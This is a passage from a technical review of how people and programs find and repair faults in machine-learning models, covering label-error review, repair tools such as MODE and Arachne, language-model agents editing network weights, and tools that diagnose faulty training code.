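Kaur and colleagues tested interpretation more directly in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. They gave respondents a tutorial and asked what the axes of three kinds of plot represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds. For each kind, about half did not understand the axis at all, and many of these people thought the scores were labels or predictions.

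The researchers had swapped the feature names in some of the plots shown to about half of the respondents, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of respondents gave ratings in favour of deployment. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings, so practice may reduce over-trust.

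Neither part of the study included a group without an explanation tool. The study therefore shows that people using these tools missed most of the faults, but not whether they would have found more or fewer without the tools. The survey respondents also could not explore the data themselves.

### Trials with and without a tool

Three papers from 2026 measure whether people found faults, comparing those who had a tool with those who did not. The tools are for database queries or the programs around models, not for trained networks.

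*AgentStepper* (2026) tests a debugger for software-development agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and change code. People with the debugger correctly identified the bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for people without it. In one task, an agent received a message that its edit had succeeded, but the code had not changed. Users could see this because the debugger displayed the code before and after each step. Only five people made the ten attempts with the debugger, so one unusually skilled person could have noticeably affected the result.

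In the much larger *I-Rex* study (2026), 237 students were given faulty queries in SQL, the standard database language, and could use a debugger that shows how a query runs step by step. Students who used it did not seem to find more bugs, but on average they finished each problem about eight minutes sooner. Because the students chose whether to use the debugger, the faster ones may have been more willing to try it. Some students found its displays intimidating at first.

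*Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) also tests whether people choose the right fix. It presents ComfyTy, a program that checks whether the connected steps of an image-generation workflow are compatible. Ten experienced users each examined six workflows with its diagnostic messages and six without. For each workflow, they had to decide whether it was faulty, find the faulty step and select a repair from a list. The messages helped them find and fix faults. Users judged valid workflows correctly in 20 of 20 cases with the messages and 19 of 20 without, so the messages did not lead them to see faults where there were none.

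ComfyTy's messages identify a specific incompatibility, whereas users looking at a heat map must work out whether anything is wrong. This may explain why ComfyTy's users did better than those in the studies of explanations. However, ComfyTy's users could not edit or run the workflows, so they did not have to check whether a repair worked.

People can correctly identify the fault in a trained network and still make the model worse. Enouen and Galhotra held six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the irrelevant concepts in image-classifying networks. Simply deleting the marked concepts made one type of network less accurate on the hardest bird pictures. The rules people wrote for Kulesza and colleagues' AutoCoder also made some classifiers worse.

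### Confirming labels that a program has flagged

People can check a list of suspicious records produced by a program instead of looking for a fault in a plot. The experiments with flipped labels described earlier simulated the person checking such a list. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) studied real errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound, and used human reviewers.

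Their program compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that example. It estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many, starting with those that the model's predictions most strongly contradict. If a comment is labeled "ordinary" but the model gives "ordinary" a probability of 0.1 and "spam" 0.9, the difference is −0.8. The program would flag that comment before one with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, where the difference is −0.2.

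Five online workers then examined each flagged example and chose the existing label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the existing label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. On average across the datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors, but the rate varied widely.

| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
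|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Without the reviewers, automatically changing every flagged label would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it fixed, and on MNIST it would have introduced far more.

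To check how reliable the workers were, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures and looked up any categories they did not know. The experts found errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and the workers in 42%, though the experts spent 67 seconds per picture and the workers spent 5. The extra time mattered more for choosing the correction. The workers accepted the program's suggested label for 25% of the pictures and the experts for 18%, because the experts more often recognised that neither the suggested label nor the original was right.

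The experts also found errors in 16% of the pictures that the program had not flagged. Most of these showed objects from two categories, and only 3% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged under the program's alternative label. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that, in total, about 20% of ImageNet's test labels have some problem. Reviewing the flagged pictures had revealed only 6%, so a reviewer who checked every flagged picture would still have missed most of the errors.

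Such errors can mislead an engineer choosing a model. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the workers had corrected. The model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last rose to first. The ranking on the full test set hardly changed, but it could change in a dataset with more errors.

### The cost of checking

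Suppose a company has a million training records and a program flags 1% of them. If one person spends 30 seconds on each flagged record, checking all 10,000 takes about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of full-time work. The total depends on who checks the records and how many people check each one.

| Reviewers for each record | Time per reviewer | Total for 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30 seconds | 83 hours |
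| Five online workers | 5 seconds | 69 hours |
| Two experts | 67 seconds | 372 hours |

The time needed to find each error also depends on how accurate the flags are. If reviewers confirm 51% of them, they find 5,100 errors in the 83 hours, or about one a minute. If they confirm only 15%, as with MNIST, each error takes 200 seconds. A person checking records at random, without flags, would need nearly 17 minutes to find each error if 3% of the records were wrong.

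Flagging therefore makes inspection much faster, but only for errors the program can detect. If 1% of the other 990,000 records are wrong, 9,900 errors remain, almost twice as many as the reviewers found. Checking every record would take more than 8,300 hours, about four years of full-time work for one person. A company would also have to repeat some checks whenever it collected new data.

### What practitioners report

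Recent interviews suggest that these difficulties affect how people work. Interviews rely on self-reports, so they are weaker evidence than measured bug-finding, but these cover real projects rather than planted faults.

Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, many of them working on self-driving cars. One engineer said that annotators had misplaced lane markings in laser-scan data. No script could detect the error, and there was "no way to check every one of them" by hand. The team therefore trained a first model, ran it on all the data and re-examined the sequences on which its loss was unusually high.

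That is the same basic approach as flagging labels by disagreement, and it also misses consistent errors, such as a kind of marking that the annotators always misplace. Gopinath and colleagues call this circular, because the team uses a model to judge the kind of data it was trained on. Other practitioners described faults that passed through several stages, each of which looked correct to the team responsible for it.

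Tracing a fault back through those stages is often manual too. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union, most of them in finance, auditing or other large organisations. One engineer's team only drew diagrams of where its data came from "when something goes wrong", and even those were incomplete. A data scientist at a bank said reconstructing a dataset's full history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Provenance systems could remove much of this work, but the practitioners' existing tools rarely tracked data along its whole path, and they recorded what had changed but not why.

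*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports early results from interviews with four academic researchers. The researchers used print statements, logs and small tests, and often checked by hand whether the tables of numbers passing through a network had the right dimensions. One thought that check would be easy to automate but that deeper problems needed a person. Another worried that a tool that did everything would depend on too many assumptions and stop being useful once one of them failed. Four people cannot represent the field, and these four were selected only if they described hands-on debugging experience.

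### Faults that no metric was written for

A person inspecting a model may notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure. Planted-fault experiments tend to hide this advantage because the researchers already know what is wrong and could have written a check for it.

One researcher whom Zohra and Johnson interviewed found that a model was especially poor at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a particular ethnic group, then collected more data with such names and retrained the model. An overall accuracy score would not have identified the group, and a score for each group would have required someone to think of that group first. Similarly, a recording of human driving can be accurate and still show bad driving, and engineers working on self-driving cars told Gopinath and colleagues that they had to judge whether the driving in their recordings was good enough to imitate.

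*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic flagging with human review to find faulty questions in nine benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Models that do well on most questions should usually do well on any particular one, so the program flags questions on which success has little or no positive correlation with success on the others. Reviewers, including two medical professionals, a psychologist specialising in mathematics tests and a native speaker of Thai, then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

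The program could flag a question but not explain what was wrong with it. One arithmetic question had the answer $7, but the grading program rejected "$7.00". In a safety test, a request for an offensive stereotype used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that wrote about actual birds scored better. The Thai speaker found a question that had no correct option because text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral seven as a three. In the arithmetic benchmark, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed.

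Truong and colleagues also tried to reduce the reviewers' work by having OpenAI's language model o1 examine 100 arithmetic questions first and give its reasons, so that people only had to check those reasons. When o1 judged a question faulty, it was right 98% of the time. But about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions had grading problems like the one with "$7.00", and only about one had a wrong answer key. The test therefore shows that a model can take over repetitive comparison of answers, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a model could replace the doctors or the Thai speaker.

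## Automated repair of trained networks

After reviewers correct a flagged label, someone still has to retrain the network and check the result. Some programs, such as MODE, are designed to automate the whole process. MODE retrains the network on selected examples, and Ma and colleagues contrasted it with tools that need inspection.

### Two kinds of bug

MODE works on one label at a time and leaves the number and arrangement of layers alone. Ma and colleagues use accuracy to define two kinds of bug:

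- A label has an under-fitting bug if its training accuracy and its test accuracy are both no higher than a threshold, *θ*.
- A label has an over-fitting bug if its training accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by more than a second threshold, *γ*.

Ma and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on what similar models achieve, for example 90% for images and 60% for language. Suppose *θ* is 90% and *γ* is 10 points. A network with 76% training accuracy and 74% test accuracy on the digit 5 has an under-fitting bug, and one with 97% and 81% has an over-fitting bug. A network with 88% and 74% meets both definitions. The two bugs need different new examples, and they give no rule for choosing which kind to add.

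### Maps of important neurons

MODE repairs a label in six steps:

1. **Choose a layer.** MODE freezes the network up to its first hidden layer, attaches a new output layer, trains only that new layer, and tests the result. It repeats this for each later layer until two successive layers give nearly the same results, then picks the earlier of the two. For over-fitting bugs, it works backward from the output.
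2. **Measure importance.** The new output layer has one weight from each neuron to each label. MODE scales these weights to lie between −1 and 1 and treats them as a map of importance. A positive value means that the neuron's feature counts toward the label, and a negative value means that it counts against it.
3. **Make two maps.** One map is for correct predictions and the other for wrong ones.
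4. **Subtract.** MODE subtracts the correct map from the faulty map.
5. **Score new examples.** It runs each new example through the network up to the chosen layer, multiplies each neuron's output by that neuron's value in the subtracted map, and adds up the results (a dot product).
6. **Retrain.** It continues training on a mixture of one selected example to every three random ones.

The choice of layer matters because early layers compute features that many labels share, while in late layers the fault may be spread thinly over many neurons. MODE uses the retrained output layer's weights instead of gradients because gradients, like LAMP's derivatives, measure only the effect of small changes.

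The third step is unclear because retraining the output layer gives one map per label, and the MODE paper does not explain how to get separate maps for correct and wrong predictions. One way would be to retrain the output layer on each group separately.

### Scoring two images

Suppose the chosen layer has three neurons. The faulty map is (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and the correct map is (0.2, 0.6, 0.5), so the difference is (0.6, −0.5, 0). The first neuron matters more for wrong predictions, the second matters more for correct ones, and the third makes no difference. MODE then scores two new images of the digit 1:

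| Image | Neuron outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.6·0.9 − 0.5·0.2 + 0·0.7 = 0.44 |
| B | (0.2, 0.8, 0.7) | 0.6·0.2 − 0.5·0.8 + 0·0.7 = −0.28 |

For an under-fitting bug, MODE prefers image B. For an over-fitting bug, it prefers image A.

The preference reverses because the faulty map comes from different mistakes in each case. For under-fitting, it comes from other digits that the network misclassified as 1s, so its high values mark misleading features, and the network should be trained on more 1s that lack them. For over-fitting, it comes from real 1s that the network misclassified as other digits, so its high values mark features of a 1 that the network has not yet learned to use. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a network trained on small zeros misclassified large zeros, so the map favoured them.

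The example leaves out two of MODE's adjustments. For over-fitting, the 1s may have been mistaken for several digits, so MODE gives each neuron the value furthest from zero in the maps for those digits. For under-fitting, MODE makes a second map of the features that best separate the label from all others, and favours examples that have them.

### The reported gains

Ma and colleagues tested MODE on 29 networks. The main experiment used 20 of them, which classified handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) or small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10). They trained each network on 30% of the data, used 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and kept 50% for repairs. For each network they chose the worst under-fitting label and the worst over-fitting label, then added images in batches of 2,000 or more.

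They compared MODE with two alternatives. One added images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that resemble real ones, and the other added images that the network had misclassified. The table gives average test accuracies.

| Added images | Faulty label, digits and clothing | Whole network, digits and clothing | Faulty label, CIFAR-10 | Whole network, CIFAR-10 |
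|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 85% | 75% | 84% |
| MODE's selection | 93% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| Best GAN | 85% | 88% | 74% | 84% |
| Misclassified images | 78% | 85% | 74% | 84% |

On digits and clothing, retraining took an average of 7 minutes with MODE and 78 with the best GAN. Some GANs produced images that people could hardly recognise, while MODE seems to have drawn on the reserve of real photographs and digits. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of choosing images well from the benefit of having better images to choose from.

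A smaller experiment separates the two. Ma and colleagues added 1,000 images from the same reserve to the training data of networks that recognised faces, detected glasses or estimated ages, using either MODE's selection or images chosen entirely at random. Accuracy on the faulty label was 4 to 16 percentage points higher with MODE in all six comparisons. For an under-fitting bug in face recognition, it rose from 64% to 86% with MODE and to 70% with random images. This is the best evidence that the maps help, although it comes from only three networks.

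All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because MODE used the test set to choose a layer and the researchers checked test accuracy after each batch to decide whether to stop. They also concluded that MODE fixed bugs "without introducing new bugs", but they based this on average accuracy and did not count the images that a network classified correctly before the repair and misclassified afterward.

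### A result that needs reproducing

The most surprising gain was for the smallest CIFAR-10 network, which had 62,000 weights. Seven minutes of training on 2,000 extra images raised its overall accuracy from 79% to 92%. Its original training set had about 18,000 images, so it reached 92% with roughly 20,000 in total.

Later papers give lower figures for much larger networks. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports 86% for VGG16, a standard image network, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) reports only 72% for another version of VGG16. Training methods differ enough that these figures do not refute the MODE result, but they are a reason to test it independently.

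No such test seems to exist, so the evidence for the gains on CIFAR-10 comes from one paper. The programmer fabriceyhc reimplemented MODE for MNIST in *mode_nn_debugging* and compared nine ways of scoring images. The project's description reports no accuracies, and it calls the choice of layer "extremely time intensive", whereas Ma et al. wrote that retraining the output layer took seconds to a few minutes. Sohn et al. left MODE out of their comparison because it needs additional training data. You et al. listed it but tested only methods from 2019 onward.

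### What MODE needs from people

Once MODE starts, it picks the layer, makes the maps, scores the examples and retrains the network without anyone looking at an image. But people must first set *θ*, *γ*, the similarity at which the search for a layer stops, and the share of selected examples. On one MNIST network, raising that share from 25% to 45% soon caused over-fitting.

The reserve requires the most work. In the main experiment it contained half of all the labelled data, more than the networks had been trained on. An engineer with that many labelled examples could train on all of them instead. Ma and colleagues report one comparison with this approach, in which an MNIST network reached 92% accuracy with all 60,000 training images and 94% with MODE's smaller selection.

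MODE also treats every label as correct. Suppose a moderator labelled polite disagreement as spam throughout the training data, the reserve and the test set. If the comment filter let some of those comments through, MODE would treat this as a bug and select more examples with the moderator's bias. Test accuracy would rise, which MODE counts as a fix, even though the filter would be worse for readers. MODE removes the need to judge each example during the repair, but it relies on the judgements people made when labelling the data.

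### How Arachne edits weights

Ma and colleagues retrained networks because they thought nobody could usefully change individual weights. A year later, Sohn and colleagues did so with Arachne, a program that needs no additional training data. It starts with a few inputs the network gets wrong and 200 it gets right, and considers only the weights leading into the output layer.

Arachne first narrows these down with two measurements: the gradient of the loss on the wrong inputs, and the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from. The forward impact shows how much the weight contributed to the result. Arachne takes the weights with the largest gradients, then discards any weight that another one beats on both measurements:

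| Weight | Gradient | Forward impact | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| *q* | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| *r* | 2 | 3 | No, because *q* is higher on both |
| *s* | 1 | 6 | Yes |

For a common error on CIFAR-10, this selection left an average of about five weights out of 40,960. It was necessary because Arachne never repaired anything when it chose weights at random.

Arachne then searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation. It creates 100 candidates, each a list of values for the selected weights, and moves them around repeatedly:

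new step = 0.73 × (last step + *r*₁ × (own best − position) + *r*₂ × (swarm's best − position))

*r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers. Each candidate thus keeps some of its momentum, but is drawn toward the best values that it has found itself and the best that any candidate has found. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten rounds without improvement. "Best" means the highest value of

(corrected + 1)/(loss on wrong inputs + 1) + (still correct + 1)/(loss on correct inputs + 1)

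Suppose Arachne starts with five wrong inputs and 200 correct ones:

| Candidate | Corrected | Loss on wrong inputs | Still correct | Loss on correct inputs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 0.1 | 183.1 |
| Patch A | 3 | 1.0 | 200 | 0.1 | 184.7 |
| Patch B | 5 | 0.2 | 190 | 0.2 | 164.2 |

Patch B corrects every error but scores lower than the unmodified network because it breaks ten correct predictions. The formula therefore steers Arachne away from patches that break correct predictions, although it can protect only the 200 correct inputs that Arachne checks.

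### Cats, dogs and the cost of a patch

Sohn and colleagues stopped training a CIFAR-10 network early so that it would make more mistakes. Its most common mistake was to label cats as dogs. They gave Arachne five of these pictures and repeated the repair 30 times. For comparison, they retrained the network on the same small set of misclassified and correctly classified pictures. The table shows how many of the network's labels for the 10,000 test pictures changed on average.

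| Pictures | Arachne fixed | Arachne broke | Retraining fixed | Retraining broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 89.8 | 5.7 | 200.1 | 3.9 |
| Dogs | 13.2 | 50.9 | 33.2 | 92.0 |
| Other eight categories | 3.2 | 41.2 | 315.7 | 356.1 |
| All | 106.2 | 97.8 | 549.0 | 452.0 |

Arachne made the network more likely to label an animal a cat, which improved its accuracy on cats but reduced it on dogs. Arachne affected the other categories much less than retraining did, but its net gain was only about 8 pictures in 10,000, compared with 97 for retraining. On Fashion MNIST, Arachne corrected 67.0 misclassified pictures but introduced 88.8 new errors, so the network became slightly less accurate overall.

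Almost none of the 200 protected pictures became misclassified after these repairs, which shows how little checking them reveals about the rest of the data. The retraining was also a weak baseline, which Sohn and colleagues call too simplistic because it used only about 200 pictures.

The side effects of patches can also accumulate. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to correct 20 new errors, one after another, in a fully trained CIFAR-10 network. It corrected 15, but accuracy on separate pictures fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, or about 115 additional errors on 5,000 pictures. The researchers conclude that a patch shifts the network's priorities without teaching it anything new, and they recommend patches only as a stopgap until someone can retrain the network properly.

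### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

Developers of repair methods have tested them on different data, and some used test data for the repair itself. A study by You and colleagues therefore compared 16 methods on five image datasets. The researchers used separate data to repair a network, choose the best version and test it, and they ran each method three times. They also measured how many correct predictions each repair made wrong.

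Arachne was among the methods. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers of test images:

| Dataset | Test images | Wrong before repair | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 105 | 13 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 689 | 37 | 38 |
| CIFAR-10S (some pictures in grey) | 10,000 | 3,446 | 148 | 163 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7,075 | 24 | 28 |

This agrees with Sohn and colleagues' own finding that Arachne breaks about as many predictions as it fixes. CARE, which estimates each neuron's causal effect on the errors before searching for new weights, did worse on CIFAR-10, fixing the predictions for about 8 images and breaking them for about 18. However, CARE was originally designed to address unfair predictions and hidden backdoors, not this task. NNrepair, which also changes particular neurons, is in You and colleagues' list but not in their tests.

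Methods that retrain the whole network, usually on new or reselected data, fixed 14.8% of errors on average, compared with 7.3% for methods that edit neurons and 6.0% for methods that alter layers. Only retraining raised overall accuracy on average, by 0.17%, while editing neurons lowered it by 1.01%. These results support Ma and colleagues' preference for retraining but contradict their claim that nobody could repair a network by changing its weights directly.

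The gains were small even for retraining. Only 11 of the 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. The largest improvement that You and colleagues highlight was about 5%, well below MODE's gains on CIFAR-10. However, the networks in their study had trained on most of the available data, while Ma and colleagues' networks had trained on 30% and so had more room to improve.

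Repairs also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot, for example, trains extra networks on parts of the data and moves the original network's weights toward those of the extra networks that get an example right. It fixed over 70% of errors on MNIST but 2.6% on CIFAR-10S, and it lowered accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten points.

Some side effects of repair do not appear in accuracy. One method that changes layers worsened a measure of unfairness between racial groups by 44% on a dataset of faces. On every dataset, a method that retrains on typical failures made networks easier to fool with slightly altered images. You et al. reduced such effects by running the original and repaired networks together and combining their predictions, but this does not explain why the effects occur. None of the 16 methods was best on every measure, so an engineer has to decide which kind of damage matters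 least.

### Language models that repair networks

In 2026 researchers began to give this work to language-model agents. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues introduced the term *weight-space programming* for reading and changing a network's weights directly, without gradient-based training. They reported that an agent raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. They warned that such an edit may come from trial and error rather than from understanding the network.

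*Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability on 42 networks with up to 230 million weights. In each network, another agent had planted two or three bugs by moving weights, reordering them or changing their signs. The agent under test had 25 minutes and could run the network up to 50 times. It received some labelled examples and a target score, but nobody told it that the network contained bugs.

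The researchers scored each repair by recovery, the share of lost performance that it restored on hidden test data. If a bug lowered accuracy from 71% to 12% and the repair raised it to 49%, recovery would be (49 − 12)/(71 − 12), or 63%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 80% and recovered at least three-quarters of the loss on 30 or 31 of the 42 networks. The next best model averaged 49%, and most of the 19 models averaged below 30%.

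The models found bugs more easily than they fixed them. Thirteen of the models edited or named a faulty part in at least two-thirds of their attempts, but many then undid a correct edit. The bugs masked one another, so correcting only one restored less than 20% of the loss and usually left the score unchanged. In a text classifier with two faults, GPT-6.2 Astra kept its first correction because the repaired layers now resembled healthy ones, and it went on to solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.2 made the same correction but undid it because the score had not changed.

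On nine of the networks, Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery rose from 25% after 25 minutes to 83% after two hours. Some weaker models scored well on the labelled examples they could see but not on the hidden ones, so the final test has to use data the agent has never had access to.

### When a script would do

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked what an agent adds to an ordinary program. They damaged image networks in ways that can happen when someone moves a network to a new system. For example, conversion software may store small grids of weights, called kernels, flipped both vertically and horizontally. The network still runs but gives poor results. Once someone knows what happened and where, flipping the kernels back repairs the network exactly.

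An agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 123 of 162 damaged networks and left all 21 undamaged ones alone. In most tests, nobody told it whether the network had a fault. A correct diagnosis led to a repair in 115 of 124 cases, and a wrong diagnosis never did.

The researchers then wrote a script to repair the kinds of fault they had used. Of 48 damaged networks, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33, so the agent added little once the researchers knew what kinds of fault to expect. On five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 networks and the script only four. The agent therefore took over the person's job of working out what had gone wrong, a step that earlier repair programs left out or set in advance.

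The agent relied on signs of what a healthy network looks like. Many image networks store the typical averages of their internal values, and the agent could compare these with what it observed. In a network without such a record, it reported no faults when faults had lowered accuracy by one to three points. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a suspect network with the original whenever it is available, because neither an agent nor a script can replace that check.

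### Faults that came from training

The bugs in both of these studies had a known fix, because someone had created them by rearranging or altering a working network. Faults that a network learns from bad data may have none. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) tests whether agents can repair such faults, using a dog-breed classifier whose last two layers had been trained further on mislabeled photographs. The agents received the table of wrong labels and a full description of the faulty training, so they did not have to find the cause. Even so, 23 of the 36 scored attempts failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's correction mainly removed a uniform shift in the weights. This shift accounted for most of the damage after brief faulty training, but a smaller share as training continued and the damage spread to other neurons.

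Results on robots are more encouraging. *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three of five edits clearly worked in new scenes:

| Task | Scenes | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Ringing a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Putting objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

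Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference, so the gains came from the specific changes made. Unlike most of Arachne's patches, these edits fixed far more than they broke. Still, the robot failed in 13 scenes where it had previously used the hammer successfully. The higher success rate alone is not enough to tell whether those failures were more dangerous than the 41 that the edit removed.

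Retraining is still a strong alternative when the right data are available. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), language models removed all 16 of the planted flaws they had detected in very small networks, and 14 of the repairs broke no correct decisions. Ordinary fine-tuning repaired all 18 networks in about three seconds each, but it typically broke three correct decisions and changed nearly every weight. A script given information about which rule was broken also repaired every network, but it broke correct decisions in six of them, including 5,074 in the worst case.

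*Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports less favourable results for agents asked to correct a distortion that affected one group of patients. When GPT-6.2 Astra had no tools and had to find the group itself, it chose the wrong one in all three attempts. When it was given the group and a calculator, it came close to the requested correction but shifted other patients' predictions more than a simple script did.

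Some of the language models' repairs to the clinical networks used weights as large as 20 million. Every repair with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran with 16-bit numbers, a less precise format that saves memory, and one repaired network got nearly half of the decisions wrong. Testing accuracy on the original system would not reveal this side effect.

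## Automated diagnosis of training programs and pipelines

Repairing a trained network by editing its weights does not help for long if the program that trained it is faulty, because the fault returns the next time the program runs. *DeepFD* (2022), which presents a tool for diagnosing training programs, raises this objection. A developer whose edit seems to work may never discover the real cause, such as an unsuitable loss function.

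### A wrong loss and a high learning rate

Suppose a programmer trains the comment filter with the wrong loss, half the squared difference between the spam probability and the correct answer, which is 1 for spam and 0 for an ordinary comment. This loss, squared error, suits a model that predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house. With the usual loss for a spam filter, the gradient for each word in a comment is the spam probability minus the correct answer. If the filter gives an ordinary comment a spam probability of 0.999, the gradient is 0.999 and training makes a large correction. Squared error multiplies this gradient by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the spam probability, and reduces it to about 0.001. The filter therefore learns almost nothing from its most confident mistakes.

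A learning rate that is too high causes a different problem. In the earlier model with one weight, which estimates the typical value of 1, 2 and 9, the best weight is 4 and the gradient is the current weight minus 4. Each training step subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate from the weight.

| Training step | Weight with a learning rate of 0.5 | Weight with a learning rate of 2.5 |
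|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | −5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 17.5 |

At the lower rate, each step halves the weight's distance from 4. At the higher rate, each step increases that distance by half, until the weight is too large for the computer to represent and the program returns "infinity" or "not a number".

In both cases, the training data are correct and no particular weight or neuron is faulty. The cause is a single line of code, so searching for influential examples or faulty neurons would miss it. But these faults often disrupt training, so a program can look for them before the model is finished.

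*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview of one research group's work, points out, however, that the same symptom can come from a badly set learning rate, wrongly scaled data, an unsuitable loss function or a layer that no longer passes on a signal.

### Five classes of fault

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, sorted such faults into 92 types. They read 1,059 code changes, bug reports and questions from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. They also interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Their taxonomy has five main classes:

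| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | Wrong type of network, too many layers, unsuitable activation function (the formula a neuron applies to its weighted sum) |
| Tensors and inputs | Arrays of numbers with incompatible dimensions, text where the program expects numbers |
| Training | Wrong labels, missing preprocessing, unsuitable loss or learning rate |
| GPU usage | Reference to the wrong graphics processor, failed parallel processing |
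| API | Missing or misplaced calls to a software library |

Training is the largest class of faults in the taxonomy by Humbatova and colleagues. They also summarise an earlier study of 175 bugs in programs that used TensorFlow, which instead separated seven root causes from four symptoms. This distinction helps with diagnosis because a tool may detect a symptom without identifying its cause.

The two kinds of source revealed different faults:

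| Fault | Mentions on GitHub and Stack Overflow | Mentions in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Array with the wrong dimensions | 21 | 5 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |

Humbatova and colleagues explain that developers cannot usually solve training problems by posting a question. This affects the evidence for diagnostic tools, which researchers have mostly tested on faults from Stack Overflow. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) examined faults from five collections, and 84% of them came from Stack Overflow. The tools described below also do not cover many data faults. For example, none is designed to detect that a join has removed most of a hospital's older patients from the data.

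### Rules for values during training

One approach is to watch the numbers inside a network as it trains and stop when they look wrong. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, did this for programs that use Keras, a popular deep-learning library. Their tool works as follows:

1. After each batch of training examples, it collects every layer's outputs before and after the activation function, its weights, and the latest changes to those weights.
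2. It averages each set of numbers. It reports a fault if an average is infinite or not a number, if it has been zero in at least a quarter of the training steps, or if it has not changed for 50 steps.
3. It also checks the loss and accuracy, and reports a fault if neither has improved for a long time.
4. It stops training and names the layer and the stage of the calculation where it found the problem.

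Wardat and colleagues tested DeepLocalize on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It detected a fault in 34 and correctly located it in 21. Three warning functions built into Keras together detected 32 but located none, so DeepLocalize's main advance was in locating faults. Because all 40 programs were faulty, a tool that always reported a fault would have detected every one, and the test does not show how often DeepLocalize would stop a healthy program.

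When DeepLocalize named the wrong place, it was often because one layer's values affect the next. In two programs, an engineer who examined only the layer it reported would have found nothing to correct. In one, the learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.001, and DeepLocalize reported a problem in the second layer. In the other, the developer had chosen the wrong loss and optimizer (the method that turns gradients into weight changes), and DeepLocalize reported the weights of the first layer.

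The rules also miss faults that produce normal-looking numbers. One developer wanted to predict values that could be negative but used ReLU in the last layer, which turned every negative output into zero. DeepLocalize did not detect the fault because training ran without any numerical error.

### Retraining when a rule is broken

*AUTOTRAINER* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that also attempts a repair. It looks for five problems:

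- **Vanishing gradient.** The gradients shrink from layer to layer until the early layers hardly learn.
- **Exploding gradient.** The gradients grow from layer to layer instead.
- **Dying ReLU.** Many neurons output zero for every input and stop learning.
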